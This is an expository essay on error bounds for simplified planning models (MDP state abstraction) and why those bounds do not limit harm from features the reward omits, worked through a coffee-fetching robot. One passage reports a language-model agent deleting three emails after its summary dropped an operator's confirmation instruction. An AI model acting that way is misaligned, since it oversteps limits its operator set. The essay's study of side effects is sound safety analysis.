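# Why error bounds for simplified planning models do not limit harm to what the models leave out

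## Planning models, dropped features and the promise of near-optimal behaviour

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means working out in advance what an agent should do, such as which job a factory should do first or how fast a driverless car should take a given street. The effects of actions are uncertain, so a planning program works from a model, which describes the situations that can arise, the actions available to the agent and the likely results of each action. Detailed models are slow to compute with, so planners simplify them. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have proved upper bounds on how much performance is lost through this simplification. In these results, performance means the score on an objective that the system's designer wrote down, which may leave out much that people care about.

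### Markov decision processes

The usual model for planning under uncertainty is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Dearden and Boutilier, in *Abstraction and Approximate Decision Theoretic Planning*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. A state describes the system at one moment, in as much detail as the model allows. An action takes the system from one state to another with some probability. The transition function gives these probabilities, written $\Pr(t \mid a, s)$ for the chance of ending up in state $t$ after doing $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, which the agent collects on entering it. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there.

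A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that assigns an action to every state. It plays the part of a plan, except that it covers every situation in the model, including those that arise when an action fails. The value of a policy is the total reward that an agent following it can expect, with later rewards counting for less: a reward $n$ steps ahead counts at $\gamma^n$ times its face value, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite, which is convenient. Dearden and Boutilier also mention an economic justification, and a reading on which the process has a chance of $1 - \gamma$ of stopping at each step, for instance because the robot breaks down. Value obeys the equation

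$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{t} \Pr(t \mid \pi(s), s)\, V^{\pi}(t)$$

The value of state $s$ is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, and $V^*$ denotes its value. Standard algorithms find such a policy exactly. Policy iteration, for example, computes the value of an initial policy, switches the action in each state where that raises the value, and repeats until no switch helps.

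### A robot that fetches coffee

Dearden and Boutilier illustrate their method with a robot that brings a user coffee from a shop across the street. Six yes/no features describe the situation: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, whether the robot is in the office (if not, it is at the shop), whether it is raining, whether the robot has an umbrella, and whether the robot is wet. Together they give $2^6 = 64$ states. The robot can cross the street, buy coffee, pick up the umbrella in the office or hand over the coffee, and each of these can fail. Crossing works nine times in ten, buying eight times in ten. Crossing in the rain without the umbrella leaves the robot wet with probability 0.9. The reward depends on two of the six features:

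| | Robot dry | Robot wet |
|---|---|---|
| User has coffee | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| User has no coffee | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Coffee is worth 0.8 per step and dryness 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1.0 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1 - 0.95) = 20$. This is the value of the states in which the user has coffee and the robot is dry, since nothing in the model takes the coffee away. If the user has coffee but the robot is wet, the value is 16, since nothing in the model dries the robot. The only difficult decision comes when it is raining and the robot is in the office, dry, with neither coffee nor umbrella. The optimal policy there is to pick up the umbrella before setting out, which has a value of 15.66.

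### Dropping features and merging states

A computer can easily handle sixty-four states, but each additional yes/no feature doubles the number, because every existing state splits into one where the feature holds and one where it does not. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of the field, note that $M$ such features produce $2^M$ states. Ten features make 1,024 states, and a full table of transition probabilities for a single action then has about a million entries. Twenty features make more than a million states.

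A clever notation helps with part of this. The survey's own office robot has 400 states, so the full table for one action has 160,000 entries, but in a favourable case 66 numbers are enough. A short description does not by itself make the problem quick to solve, however. Standard policy iteration still goes through the states one by one, and each round takes time roughly proportional to the cube of their number. On that estimate, removing a single yes/no feature halves the number of states and cuts the work per round to about an eighth.

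Boutilier and colleagues describe a trade-off that gives modellers a reason to leave things out. More detail in the states often improves the predictions, but it also enlarges the set of states and can increase the computation needed to make a decision. Operations researchers often choose what to omit by hand, building a model that ignores whatever they consider irrelevant. AI researchers have put more effort into automating this step, since they cannot count on every user having an analyst's skill.

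This step is generally called state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) defines it as a function that maps every state of the original problem (the ground model) to a state of a smaller one (the abstract model). Dropping a feature is one way to merge states. If the planner ignores rain, any two states that differ only in rain become one. Abel's example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. Only the distance along the hallway matters for getting out, so a grid of $N \times M$ cells shrinks to $M$ abstract states.

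For the coffee robot, Dearden and Boutilier keep three features: whether the user has coffee, which has the larger influence on the reward, and the two that delivery depends on, the robot's location and whether it is carrying coffee. They drop rain, umbrella and wetness. This leaves eight abstract states, each standing for eight ground states. The policy computed from this smaller model picks an optimal action in all but one of the 64 ground states. The exception is the rainy office, where the robot walks out without the umbrella.

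From that state, the simplified policy is worth about 12.6, calculated from the published probabilities, and the optimal policy is worth 15.66. The difference of about 3.1 is the value loss, which is the best achievable expected score on the designer's objective minus the expected score of the policy actually used. Abel uses the term slightly differently, for the gap in value between the optimal policy and the best policy that the abstract states can express. That gap is the least that anyone using the abstraction could lose. A value-loss bound is a theorem that caps the loss caused by planning in the abstract model. It is useful in practice because a planner can have the cap without first solving the ground model.

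Researchers are still deriving such bounds. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds how much an agent can lose in one episode when it treats each block of merged states as a single state. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a bound for abstractions that map infinitely many states to finitely many.

Agents built on language models also simplify when a short summary replaces a long record of their work. In one case in *The Missing Boundary* (2026), an operator had told an agent not to alter, send, archive or delete any message in a mailbox without confirmation. The summary left out this instruction, and the agent deleted three messages. The parallel with planning models is loose because such a summary is not a map between the states of an MDP, and because the operator had written the constraint down, which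 designers often fail to do.

### What the designer wrote down and what people care about

The reward table is the coffee robot's stated objective, $R$. The robot's value is a discounted sum of expected rewards from that table, and value loss is the difference between two such sums. The table includes the robot's wetness, so the value loss still counts the reward lost by ignoring wetness, the 3.1 above, even though the planner dropped wetness from the model.

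One in ten attempts to hand over the coffee in the office ends in what Dearden and Boutilier call a coffee spill. The model records only that the robot no longer has the coffee. None of its 64 states includes the condition of the floor, which the user presumably cares about. The full evaluation, $U$, is a score that counts everything the people affected care about, including the floor. The condition of the floor is an omitted feature, meaning that it affects $U$ but not $R$.

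Even the "detailed" ground model is only somebody's description of the world, and here it also lacks a feature for coffee on the floor. A designer could add that as a seventh feature and plan with all 128 states, but leave the reward table unchanged. The floor would still be an omitted feature, because the rewards would be the same whether or not there was coffee on the carpet.

$R$ can differ from $U$ even if what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that one can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Much work on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward by trial and error, starts from it. Abel adopts it as a working assumption and adds that it deserves closer philosophical treatment. It implies that some reward function captures what people want from the coffee robot, but not that the designer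 has found it.

There are good reasons to expect that the designer has not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which leave gaps because a complete one would be impossible or too costly to write, and concludes that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible". In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formal model of this gap (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021), $L$ attributes of the world matter to the person for whom the agent acts, but the reward function covers only $J < L$ of them. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a designer who worries in advance that a robot might knock over a vase can add a penalty for that, but it may not be feasible to do the same for every possible disruption.

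Researchers call the resulting damage a negative side effect, meaning an undesired effect of an agent's actions that its model or objective did not account for. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, apply the term to any undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones, while Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, restrict it to immediate effects. In one documented case from the earlier paper, a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. The paper also gives the example of a robot that may dirty a rug while pushing a box across it. Similarly, a driverless car that was carefully tested for yielding to pedestrians may still drive through a puddle without slowing down and splash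 people nearby, because driving fast is optimal when the objective is to minimise travel time.

Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons why designers miss such effects. Some effects are hard to foresee. Others appear only when a product is used in surroundings unlike those in which it was tested, as when a vacuum cleaner in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Users also differ in what they mind. Better sensors do not solve the problem, because a robot may detect that it has scratched a wall without having any information that scratches are unwelcome. Such effects can also occur when the objective is good. In Boston, seagulls standing in the street stopped driverless cars. The rule against hitting obstacles was sound, but the cars' software lacked the knowledge that edging forward would startle the birds into moving.

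An agent can do its task well and still cause side effects. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot's model includes everything it needs for its task and omits only details unrelated to that task. They point out that when the reward function is incomplete, even an optimal policy can have side effects, such as breaking a vase on the shortest path to the goal.

Suppose a theorem guarantees a small value loss for the coffee robot's eight-state plan. The robot will then do nearly as well as any robot could on the combined goal of getting the user coffee and staying dry. Does that guarantee also limit the mess on the office floor? Would a similar guarantee protect the rug under the box, or the bystander next to the puddle?

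## What the bounds guarantee, and the case for relying on them

For the coffee robot, Dearden and Boutilier prove that their way of simplifying a model can lose at most a certain amount of value, which a planner can calculate from the reward table and the discount factor. The designer describes the actions and rewards and decides how coarse the model may be, and a program does the rest.

### From the reward table to a smaller model

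The program first ranks the features in the reward table by their influence on the reward. To measure a feature's influence, it fixes that feature and checks how much the reward can still vary. The reward lies between 0.8 and 1.0 if the user has coffee and between 0 and 0.2 if not, so the remaining range is 0.2 either way. Fixing whether the robot is wet leaves a range of 0.8. A planner starting from a single feature should therefore choose whether the user has coffee.

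The program then traces back through the action descriptions. Whenever an action can change a feature on the list, the program adds every feature on which that effect depends, and it repeats this until there is nothing left to add. Handing over the coffee works only if the robot is in the office and carrying coffee, so the program adds those two features. Buying coffee and crossing the street depend only on the robot's location, which is already on the list, so the search stops at three features. Rain and the umbrella stay out because they affect only whether the robot gets wet. If the designer had kept wetness, the search would have added both, and the model would have kept all 64 states.

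What the search picks up also depends on how the designer describes the actions. Crossing the street changes the robot's location and may make it wet, and Dearden and Boutilier list these two effects separately. If they had listed them together, the same search would have picked up rain and the umbrella, although neither affects where the robot ends up.

Next, the program deletes all other features from the action descriptions. Since it has kept everything that influences the three remaining features, all ground states in an abstract state have the same chance of moving to any given other abstract state. For example, there are eight ground states in which the robot is in the office with coffee and the user has none. They differ in rain, umbrella and wetness, but the handover succeeds with probability 0.8 in each. The abstract model is therefore a proper MDP with exact probabilities that standard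 algorithms can solve.

Only the rewards are approximate. Where merged states have different rewards, the program uses the midpoint of their range, which is 0.9 if the user has coffee and 0.1 if not. The midpoint minimizes the largest error, which the theorem depends on, though an average might produce better behaviour in typical cases. Policy iteration solves the eight-state model in about 2% of the time it needs for the full one. In each ground state, the robot then takes the action chosen for the corresponding abstract state.

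### The theorem and its proof

The reward span of an abstract state is the difference between the highest and the lowest reward among the ground states merged into it. Let $\delta$ be the largest reward span in the abstract model, and let $\pi$ be the policy that the program computes. The main theorem of Dearden and Boutilier holds for every ground state $s$:

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

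For the coffee robot, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, so the loss is at most 3.8. The best state in the problem is worth 20.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps still to come. A midpoint reward is wrong by at most $\delta/2$, and with no steps to come this is the whole error. Suppose that the abstract model misjudges the value of $k$ further steps by at most $E_k$. With $k+1$ steps to come, it misjudges the value by at most $\delta/2$ for the present reward plus $\gamma E_k$ for the rest. The transitions add nothing, because they are exact. In the limit, the error is at most

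$$\frac{\delta}{2}\left(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\delta}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

Dearden and Boutilier use this argument twice. They first show that the value the abstract model assigns to its policy is within this distance of the policy's true value, and then that the best value in the abstract model is within the same distance of $V^*$. The best action may differ between the two models, but this doesn't add to the error because each action is the best in its own model. The two bounds add up to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The last step subtracts $\delta$, since both policies start in the same state and receive the same first reward.

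The result is easier to see when the rewards add up, as they do here. The eight-state model gets the coffee part of the problem exactly right, because none of the deleted features affects the coffee. At worst, the robot forgoes all the reward it could have earned by staying dry, which from the next step onwards is worth at most $0.95 \times 0.2 / 0.05 = 3.8$. In such cases the bound is the total value of the rewards left out of the model.

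Dearden and Boutilier acknowledge that their bound is absolute, not relative to what the robot could have achieved. If getting coffee turned out to be impossible, staying dry would be all the robot could do for its user, and the simplified plan might fail to keep it dry.

### How large the losses are in practice

In the rainy office, the robot loses about 3.1 of the 3.8 that the theorem allows. It could easily have lost more, because once the user has coffee, all actions are equally good in the eight-state model. The program happened to choose another attempt at a handover, which has no effect. Dearden and Boutilier note that it might as well have chosen to cross the street, sending the robot into the rain for no reason. On their probabilities, a dry robot without an umbrella would then lose 3.78.

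The larger test has 2,048 states. The robot also fetches a bun and the mail, and each step adds 1.0 to the reward if the user has coffee, 0.7 for the bun, 0.3 if no mail is waiting and 0.1 if the robot is dry. The optimal values range from 22.4 to 42.0.

| States in the model | Rewards ignored | Computing time | Average loss | Largest loss | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | bun, mail, dryness | 0.34 s | 8.26 | 19.6 | 20.9 |
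| 64 | mail, dryness | 1.03 s | 3.27 | 7.39 | 7.6 |
| 256 | dryness | 9.74 s | 0.22 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2,048 | none | 1,588 s | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The largest losses are very close to the bounds, so the theorem does not greatly overstate the loss in the worst state. The average losses are much smaller. With 256 states, the planner loses 0.22 on average and needs less than 1% of the computing time.

The results were worse in a second problem, where an agent has to clean, paint and join two objects. Cutting 512 states to 32 reduced value by 5.99 on average, and no state was worth more than 20. The largest loss was 10.0 and the bound was 11.4, so a planner who checked the bound first would have known the plan might be poor.

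A planner who finds the bound too high can set an acceptable loss and add features, the most influential first, until the bound falls below it. If the planner ignores none of the features in the reward table, $\delta$ is zero and the abstract policy is optimal. The planner can also use the rough solution as a starting point. When Dearden and Boutilier started policy iteration from the 64-state policy, it found the optimal policy for all 2,048 states in 588 seconds instead of 1,588. A third option is for the robot to search ahead from its current state, using the 64-state values as a guide. Searching four steps ahead instead of one cut the average loss from 3.35 to 0.45 and took about a second per decision.

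### Merging states that are only similar

The method works only if the planner can delete features without affecting the ones that remain, and small changes to a problem can prevent this. Suppose a wet robot drops the coffee three times in ten and a dry one twice in ten. Wetness now affects the delivery, so the backward search adds wetness, then rain and the umbrella, and the model does not shrink.

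Dearden and Boutilier let the planner ignore such a difference by using the midpoint, one in four, and they add a term to the bound to cover the error. This term depends on the states' values, which the planner has not yet computed. A cruder version uses the highest and lowest values that any state could have. For the coffee robot it comes to 41.8, more than twice the value of the best state, so it rules nothing out. Dearden and Boutilier describe the difficulty of finding tight bounds for such cases as one of the two main weaknesses of their approach.

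Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016) treat similarity more generally in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They prove bounds for four ways of merging states that are nearly alike, with all rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their central quantity is the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves optimally from then on.

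The simplest rule merges two states only if their optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. The loss is then at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof has three steps:

1. The action values in the abstract model are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. To show this, the authors imagine a process that follows the abstract model for some number of steps and then switches to the ground model. Each additional abstract step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, discounted by how far ahead it lies.
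2. The action that looks best in the abstract model is therefore at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ worse than the truly best one. In the worst case, the model overrates the action it picks by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and underrates the best action by the same amount.
3. The agent may make a mistake of this size at every step. Adding up the discounted mistakes divides by $1-\gamma$ once more.

Another rule compares the models themselves, merging states if their rewards and their chances of reaching each abstract state differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The remaining two rules compare each action's share of a total over all actions available in the same state. One uses the action values directly, while the other uses a Boltzmann distribution, which replaces each value $x$ with $e^x$ before taking shares. Both also assume that the states' totals differ by at most a constant $k$ times $\varepsilon$.

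With $\gamma = 0.95$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 20, so a bound of 20 or more on the loss is uninformative. The table shows when the bound reaches 20, for $n$ abstract states and $m$ actions.

| What must be similar | Cap on the loss | Empty from |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\varepsilon = 0.025$ |
| Rewards and transitions | $\frac{2\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma(n-1))}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\varepsilon \approx 0.0026$ for $n = 10$, or $0.00026$ for $n = 100$ |
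| Plain shares | $\frac{2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\varepsilon \approx 0.0003$ for $m = 4$, or less if $k > 0$ |
| Boltzmann shares | $\frac{2\varepsilon\,(m/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon k+k)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\varepsilon \approx 0.0003$ for $m = 4$, or less if $k > 0$ |

The cap for similar rewards and transitions is so loose because the chance of reaching each abstract state may be slightly off, and these errors add up across the abstract states. The table shows an improved version. In his dissertation, Abel reports that Taïga and colleagues found a mistake in the original proof and tightened the result by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 here. For a ground model with 100 states, the original cap was vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.000013.

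The Boltzmann result deserves less confidence than the others. Its proof replaces $e^x$ with $1 + x$, which is accurate only for $x$ near zero, but action values can reach 20. The resulting error terms appear in part of the derivation but are missing from its last line.

Even for the simplest rule, a general bound can be much looser than one that uses more information about the model. Some of the states that the eight-state coffee model merges differ by 4 in their optimal action values, so the general formula caps the loss at 3,200. Dearden and Boutilier get a bound of 3.8 for the same abstraction because they also use the fact that its transitions are exact.

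### Experiments with similar states

Abel and colleagues tested the rule based on optimal action values in five small simulated problems, all with a discount factor of 0.95. In one, an agent earns its reward at the top of a grid with ten rows and four columns. All the cells in a row have the same action values, so the 40 states shrink to ten at $\varepsilon = 0$ with no loss of value. A random problem with 100 states did not shrink at $\varepsilon = 0$, because no two of its states had identical action values. As $\varepsilon$ increased, the number of states and the value both fell gradually.

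A taxi problem with 626 states behaved differently. The number of states hardly changed up to about $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Between 0.02 and 0.025 the model shrank and the policy kept its full value, but beyond that the value fell sharply. The authors explain that the taxi earns a reward only by delivering its passengers, so it earns nothing once the model merges states that the taxi must tell apart to deliver them. In the random problem, many policies are nearly as good as the best one, so there is usually a decent substitute.

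The measured losses were often far below the theoretical caps. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ the cap is 16 out of a possible 20, and the taxi lost nothing. The authors illustrate several of their abstractions at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the formula gives a cap of 400. That is more than the maximum possible loss, so the theorem does not explain the good behaviour found in experiments at that setting. The experiments also do not show that a planner saves time, because the authors solved each problem completely before deciding which states to merge, in order to find out how far a model can shrink.

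### Relabelled actions and learned abstractions

Some problems contain repetition that merging states alone cannot remove. In a grid that is symmetrical about its diagonal, going east from one cell may be equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, therefore merge pairs of states and actions, and they allow the match to be inexact. The smaller model uses a weighted average of the rewards and transitions of the pairs it merges. Their bound on the loss is

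$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(K_r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\delta_{r'}\,\frac{K_p}{2}\right)$$

Here $K_r$ is the largest error in the rewards, $K_p$ is the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any pair, and $\delta_{r'}$ is the range of rewards in the smaller model. The coffee robot's model has $K_p = 0$ and $K_r = 0.1$, which gives a bound of 4.0, just above the earlier 3.8.

Errors in the transitions raise the bound much more. In one of Ravindran and Barto's examples, going east succeeds nine times in ten and going north eight times in ten, and a failed move leaves the agent where it was. If the smaller model uses 0.85 for both, $K_p$ is 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards that range from 0 to 1, the bound is 38 even if the rewards match perfectly, which is more than the largest possible loss of 20. Ravindran and Barto acknowledge that their definition allows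 a match between any two MDPs, and that the bound is then too loose to be useful. They add that the actual loss can still be zero, because the best action depends only on how the values are ranked.

So far, the planner has had a complete model to simplify, but much of Abel's dissertation is about agents that have to find a good abstraction from experience. For an agent that faces one task after another, he proves how many solved tasks are enough to compute an abstraction that is likely to preserve good behaviour. One of his algorithms lets the designer choose how much value to give up for a smaller model. He also proves that certain combinations of merged states and longer courses of action preserve near-optimal behaviour in any finite MDP.

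He wants an abstraction to be easy to find, make decisions faster, and allow near-optimal behaviour. Any two of these are trivial to achieve together. Keeping every state takes no work and loses no value, but it saves no time. An agent could instead merge all states that have the same best action, but it would first have to solve the whole problem that the abstraction was meant to simplify. A small value loss is therefore worth having only if the abstraction is also easy to find and makes decisions faster.

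### Putting every concern into the reward function

All these results take the reward function as given. Their defenders can reply that this is appropriate, because the reward function is where a designer states what matters.

The reply depends on how much a reward function can express. Abel argues that it can define any task with a goal, by giving a positive reward when the agent reaches the goal and none otherwise. It can also define tasks that never end, such as running a lift or regulating the energy on a power grid. Dearden and Boutilier describe a factory that wants to produce as much as possible while taking account of safety, labour and maintenance. They say a good plan may skip the test for a certain fault if the fault is rare enough and costs little enough. On this view, safety does not need a separate mechanism, because the planner will weigh it against everything else once the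 designer has decided how much it is worth.

Suppose the designer adds the state of the floor to the model and deducts 0.3 for every step on which coffee stains it. If the planner ignores both the floor and the robot's wetness, the reward span rises to 0.5 and the bound to 9.5, which clearly indicates that the abstract model now leaves out too much. A spill depends on where the robot is and whether it is carrying coffee, and the abstract model already contains both. Keeping the floor therefore only increases the abstract model from eight states to 16, and the bound returns to 3.8.

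Defenders can also point out that simplification is not to blame for missing a concern that nobody wrote down, since planning with every ground state would miss it too. A value-loss bound limits the error that comes from using a smaller model. Mistakes in the objective are a separate matter, and people can read, debate and correct the objective because it is in one place. The bound covers only what is in the table, but a designer who learns about the coffee stains can add a line, and the same theorem then applies to the new table.

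## Why the bounds say nothing about omitted features

Defenders of the bounds correctly distinguish a mistake in the objective from a mistake in the model. A short derivation shows that every number in a value-loss bound comes from the stated objective or the two models, so damage that the objective omits can grow to any size without changing the bound.

### Splitting the full evaluation

Let $H(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ contains some kind of damage that the reward function omits, and 0 otherwise. Let $h$ be the badness of one step of that damage, in the same units as the reward. If nothing else is missing, the full evaluation is

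$$U(s) = R(s) - h\,H(s)$$

Expected discounted sums can be added term by term, so a policy's score on $U$ splits in the same way. Write $D^{\pi}(s)$ for the discounted number of steps with damage that one should expect if the agent starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Then

$$V_U^{\pi}(s) = V^{\pi}(s) - h\,D^{\pi}(s)$$

Suppose the planner settles on $\pi$, while another policy $\pi'$ would do less damage. The best achievable score on $U$, written $V_U^*$, is at least as high as the score of $\pi'$, so

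$$V_U^*(s) - V_U^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; h\left(D^{\pi}(s) - D^{\pi'}(s)\right) - \left(V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi'}(s)\right)$$

The second bracket is the reward that the more careful policy gives up. Neither bracket depends on $h$, because the planner chose $\pi$ without using $h$. The first bracket is positive, so the loss under $U$ grows without bound as $h$ increases, eventually in proportion to $h$.

The bound for the coffee robot, $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, contains only the discount factor and the largest reward span, which is a difference between values of $R$. Changing $h$ changes neither. The cruder bound for inexact transitions also uses the highest and lowest values that any state could have, but Dearden and Boutilier calculate these from the reward table too. The four bounds of Abel and colleagues depend on rewards, transitions, the numbers of states and actions, and optimal action values,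 which are also calculated using $R$.

A tighter bound of the same kind would not limit harm to omitted features. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* gives a bound on the loss in one episode that is already tight up to a constant factor, and the paper's bounds depend on the abstraction only through a measure of its representation error. The paper counts an abstraction as exact if merged states have the same rewards and the same chances of moving to each block of merged states. Two states that differ only in whether the carpet is stained meet this condition if the reward does not depend on the stain and the stain affects nothing else that the abstract model keeps.

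The largest possible value also does not limit what can go wrong. In the setting of Abel and colleagues, that value was 20. They say that scaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 loses no generality, which is true for comparing policies on $R$. But the scaling fixes only the range of $R$, and the omitted damage may be much larger on the same scale.

No value-loss bound, even one for $U$, covers all damage. The loss compares a policy's score with the best achievable score, so it includes only damage that another policy would have avoided. If a robot has to push a box across a room and a rug covers the whole floor, every policy that does the job dirties the rug, so the loss can be zero even though the damage is considerable.

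### Mud on the office floor

Suppose the coffee robot is at the shop with the coffee. It is dry and has an umbrella, but its wheels are muddy, and driving into the office with muddy wheels will permanently ruin the floor. It can wipe its wheels first, which takes one step and always works, and the wheels then stay clean.

In Dearden and Boutilier's table of optimal values, this state is worth 17.92 on the stated objective, and the best action is to cross the street. If the robot wipes its wheels first, it collects the present reward of 0.2 and is then in the same position one step later:

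$$0.2 + 0.95 \times 17.92 \approx 17.22$$

Wiping therefore costs about 0.70 of task value. If the robot doesn't wipe, it reaches the office with probability 0.9 at each attempt. From then on, the damage of $h$ per step adds up to $20h$. Its expected value $D_h$, seen from the shop, satisfies

$$D_h = 0.95\left(0.9 \times 20h + 0.1\,D_h\right)$$

which gives $D_h \approx 18.9h$. Wiping is the better choice on $U$ as soon as $h$ exceeds about 0.04, a fifth of what the reward table gives for a dry robot.

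The eight-state plan and the optimal plan for all 64 states both send the robot straight across, so the value loss in this state is zero. The table compares this loss with the loss under $U$.

| Badness of a ruined floor per step ($h$) | Loss on $R$ | Bound | Loss on $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.8 | 1,889 |

At $h = 100$ the damage comes to about 1,890, less the 0.70 that the robot saved by not wiping. This value of $h$ is extreme for a ruined floor, since it makes each step with one 125 times as bad as a step without coffee, but it would be less extreme if the robot scalded somebody. The calculation and the bound are the same in both cases.

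Dearden and Boutilier note that the abstract solution is optimal if the planner keeps every feature that affects the reward. Suppose we add muddy wheels and a ruined floor to the ground model as two more yes/no features, giving 256 states, without changing the reward table. The planner keeps the original six features and deletes the two new ones. States merged together have equal rewards and equal chances of moving to each abstract state. The abstract model therefore has no error with respect to $R$, and its best policy is optimal for $R$ in all 256 states.

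The same policy drives mud into the office. Its loss under $U$ is still $18.9h - 0.70$, although the bound has fallen from 3.8 to zero. "Optimal" in the theorem means optimal for the reward table $R$, and the policy is not optimal under $U$.

Deleting a feature also changes how the model represents protective actions. Once muddy wheels are gone from the model, wiping them has no effect there except to delay the coffee. Similarly, Dearden and Boutilier's simplified eight-state model keeps the action of fetching the umbrella, but that action never changes anything in the model.

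### How planners break ties

In the muddy-wheels example, protecting the floor slightly reduces the reward. Often it would not reduce the reward at all, but the planner may still choose the harmful action.

In a footnote, Dearden and Boutilier say that the robot chose arbitrarily among the actions that tie once the user has coffee, and they call these actions "harmless", in quotation marks. One of these actions could get the robot wet, but the reward table at least includes that harm, and the bound of 3.8 allows for it.

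If the robot has the umbrella, it stays dry wherever it goes, so all policies from that point on tie at exactly 20, even in the full model. Suppose the ground by the shop has since turned to mud. A robot that keeps crossing the street will come back with muddy wheels and ruin the floor. With the published probabilities, the expected damage is about $17.9h$, or 1,785 at $h = 100$. A robot that stays in the office earns the same reward and does no damage.

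The program's initial choice of action determines which of the two the user gets. Policy iteration switches only to a strictly better action, and these states have none, so the program keeps its initial choice. Listing the actions in a different order might have changed that choice and prevented the damage to the floor.

### What a limit on the omitted damage would add

The argument so far does not show that the damage is infinite in any particular case. Suppose somebody can establish that omitted damage costs at most $C$ per step. Let $B$ be the value-loss bound. The best policy for $U$ cannot score higher on $R$ than $V^*$, and its omitted damage is at least zero. The planner's policy scores at least $V^* - B$ on $R$, and its omitted damage adds up to at most $C/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting one from the other gives

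$$V_U^*(s) - V_U^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; B + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}$$

For the ruined floor with $h = 100$, $C$ is 100 and the cap is $3.8 + 2{,}000$. The actual loss is 1,889, not far below the cap. Nearly all of the cap comes from $C$, and using more computing time for a finer abstraction could reduce the cap by at most 3.8.

Here, calling the loss under $U$ "without limit" means that the theorem provides no $C$. A limit may well exist, since a light, slow robot can do only limited harm in a step and a floor has a replacement cost. But putting a number on $C$ requires evidence about the robot and its surroundings that is not in the reward table, including some idea of the worst thing the table leaves out.

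The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes the cap sensitive to the discount factor. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the second term from 2,000 to 10,000. Dearden and Boutilier are not concerned about the same factor in their own bound, because value accumulates over time just as losses do, and they consider relative loss to be what matters. That reasoning works for $R$, where the loss per step can never exceed the range of the rewards. For omitted damage, the relative loss can be as large as $C$ divided by the reward per step, which is about 100 for the ruined floor.

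### Three ways for a feature to be missing

People use "left out of the model" for situations that the theorems treat very differently.

| Where the feature appears | Example | Does the bound cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| In $R$, but the planner drops it | The robot's wetness | Yes, through the reward span |
| In the ground model, but not in $R$ | The floor, once a designer adds it as a feature but not to the reward table | No |
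| In neither | The floor in the original 64-state model | No |

The theorem is designed for cases like the robot's wetness, but it limits that harm only while the reward table includes it. If the designer decides that dryness is too minor to mention and rewards the robot for coffee alone, the eight-state model has a reward span of zero, and the bound falls from 3.8 to zero. The robot's behaviour doesn't change, and it still walks out into the rain without the umbrella. The bound improves only because the objective leaves out dryness, so a reader who sees only the two bounds could easily prefer the design that ignores it.

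By design, the method tends to remove features that are in the ground model but not in $R$. Dearden and Boutilier's program starts from the reward table, so it would keep the floor only if the floor affected another feature it keeps, for example if mud made the robot slip and drop the coffee. Even then, the plan would protect the floor only to the extent that the coffee depended on it.

Methods that learn an abstraction from data can also leave out features that don't affect the reward. The method in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) separates the agent's observations into a minimal representation that causes reward and "everything else". It trains on several environments at once and penalizes the representation if a classifier can use it to tell which environment an observation came from. This is sensible if the aim is to earn the same reward in new environments. But if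 the reward doesn't depend on rugs, a rug belongs to "everything else", and the agent's policy will not respond to it.

A designer with such a ground model can at least check for damage that someone has thought of. The equation for the value of a policy works for any function of the state, so the designer can replace $R$ with $H$ and compute how often a given policy ruins the floor. This check takes extra work on the larger model and does not use the value-loss bound.

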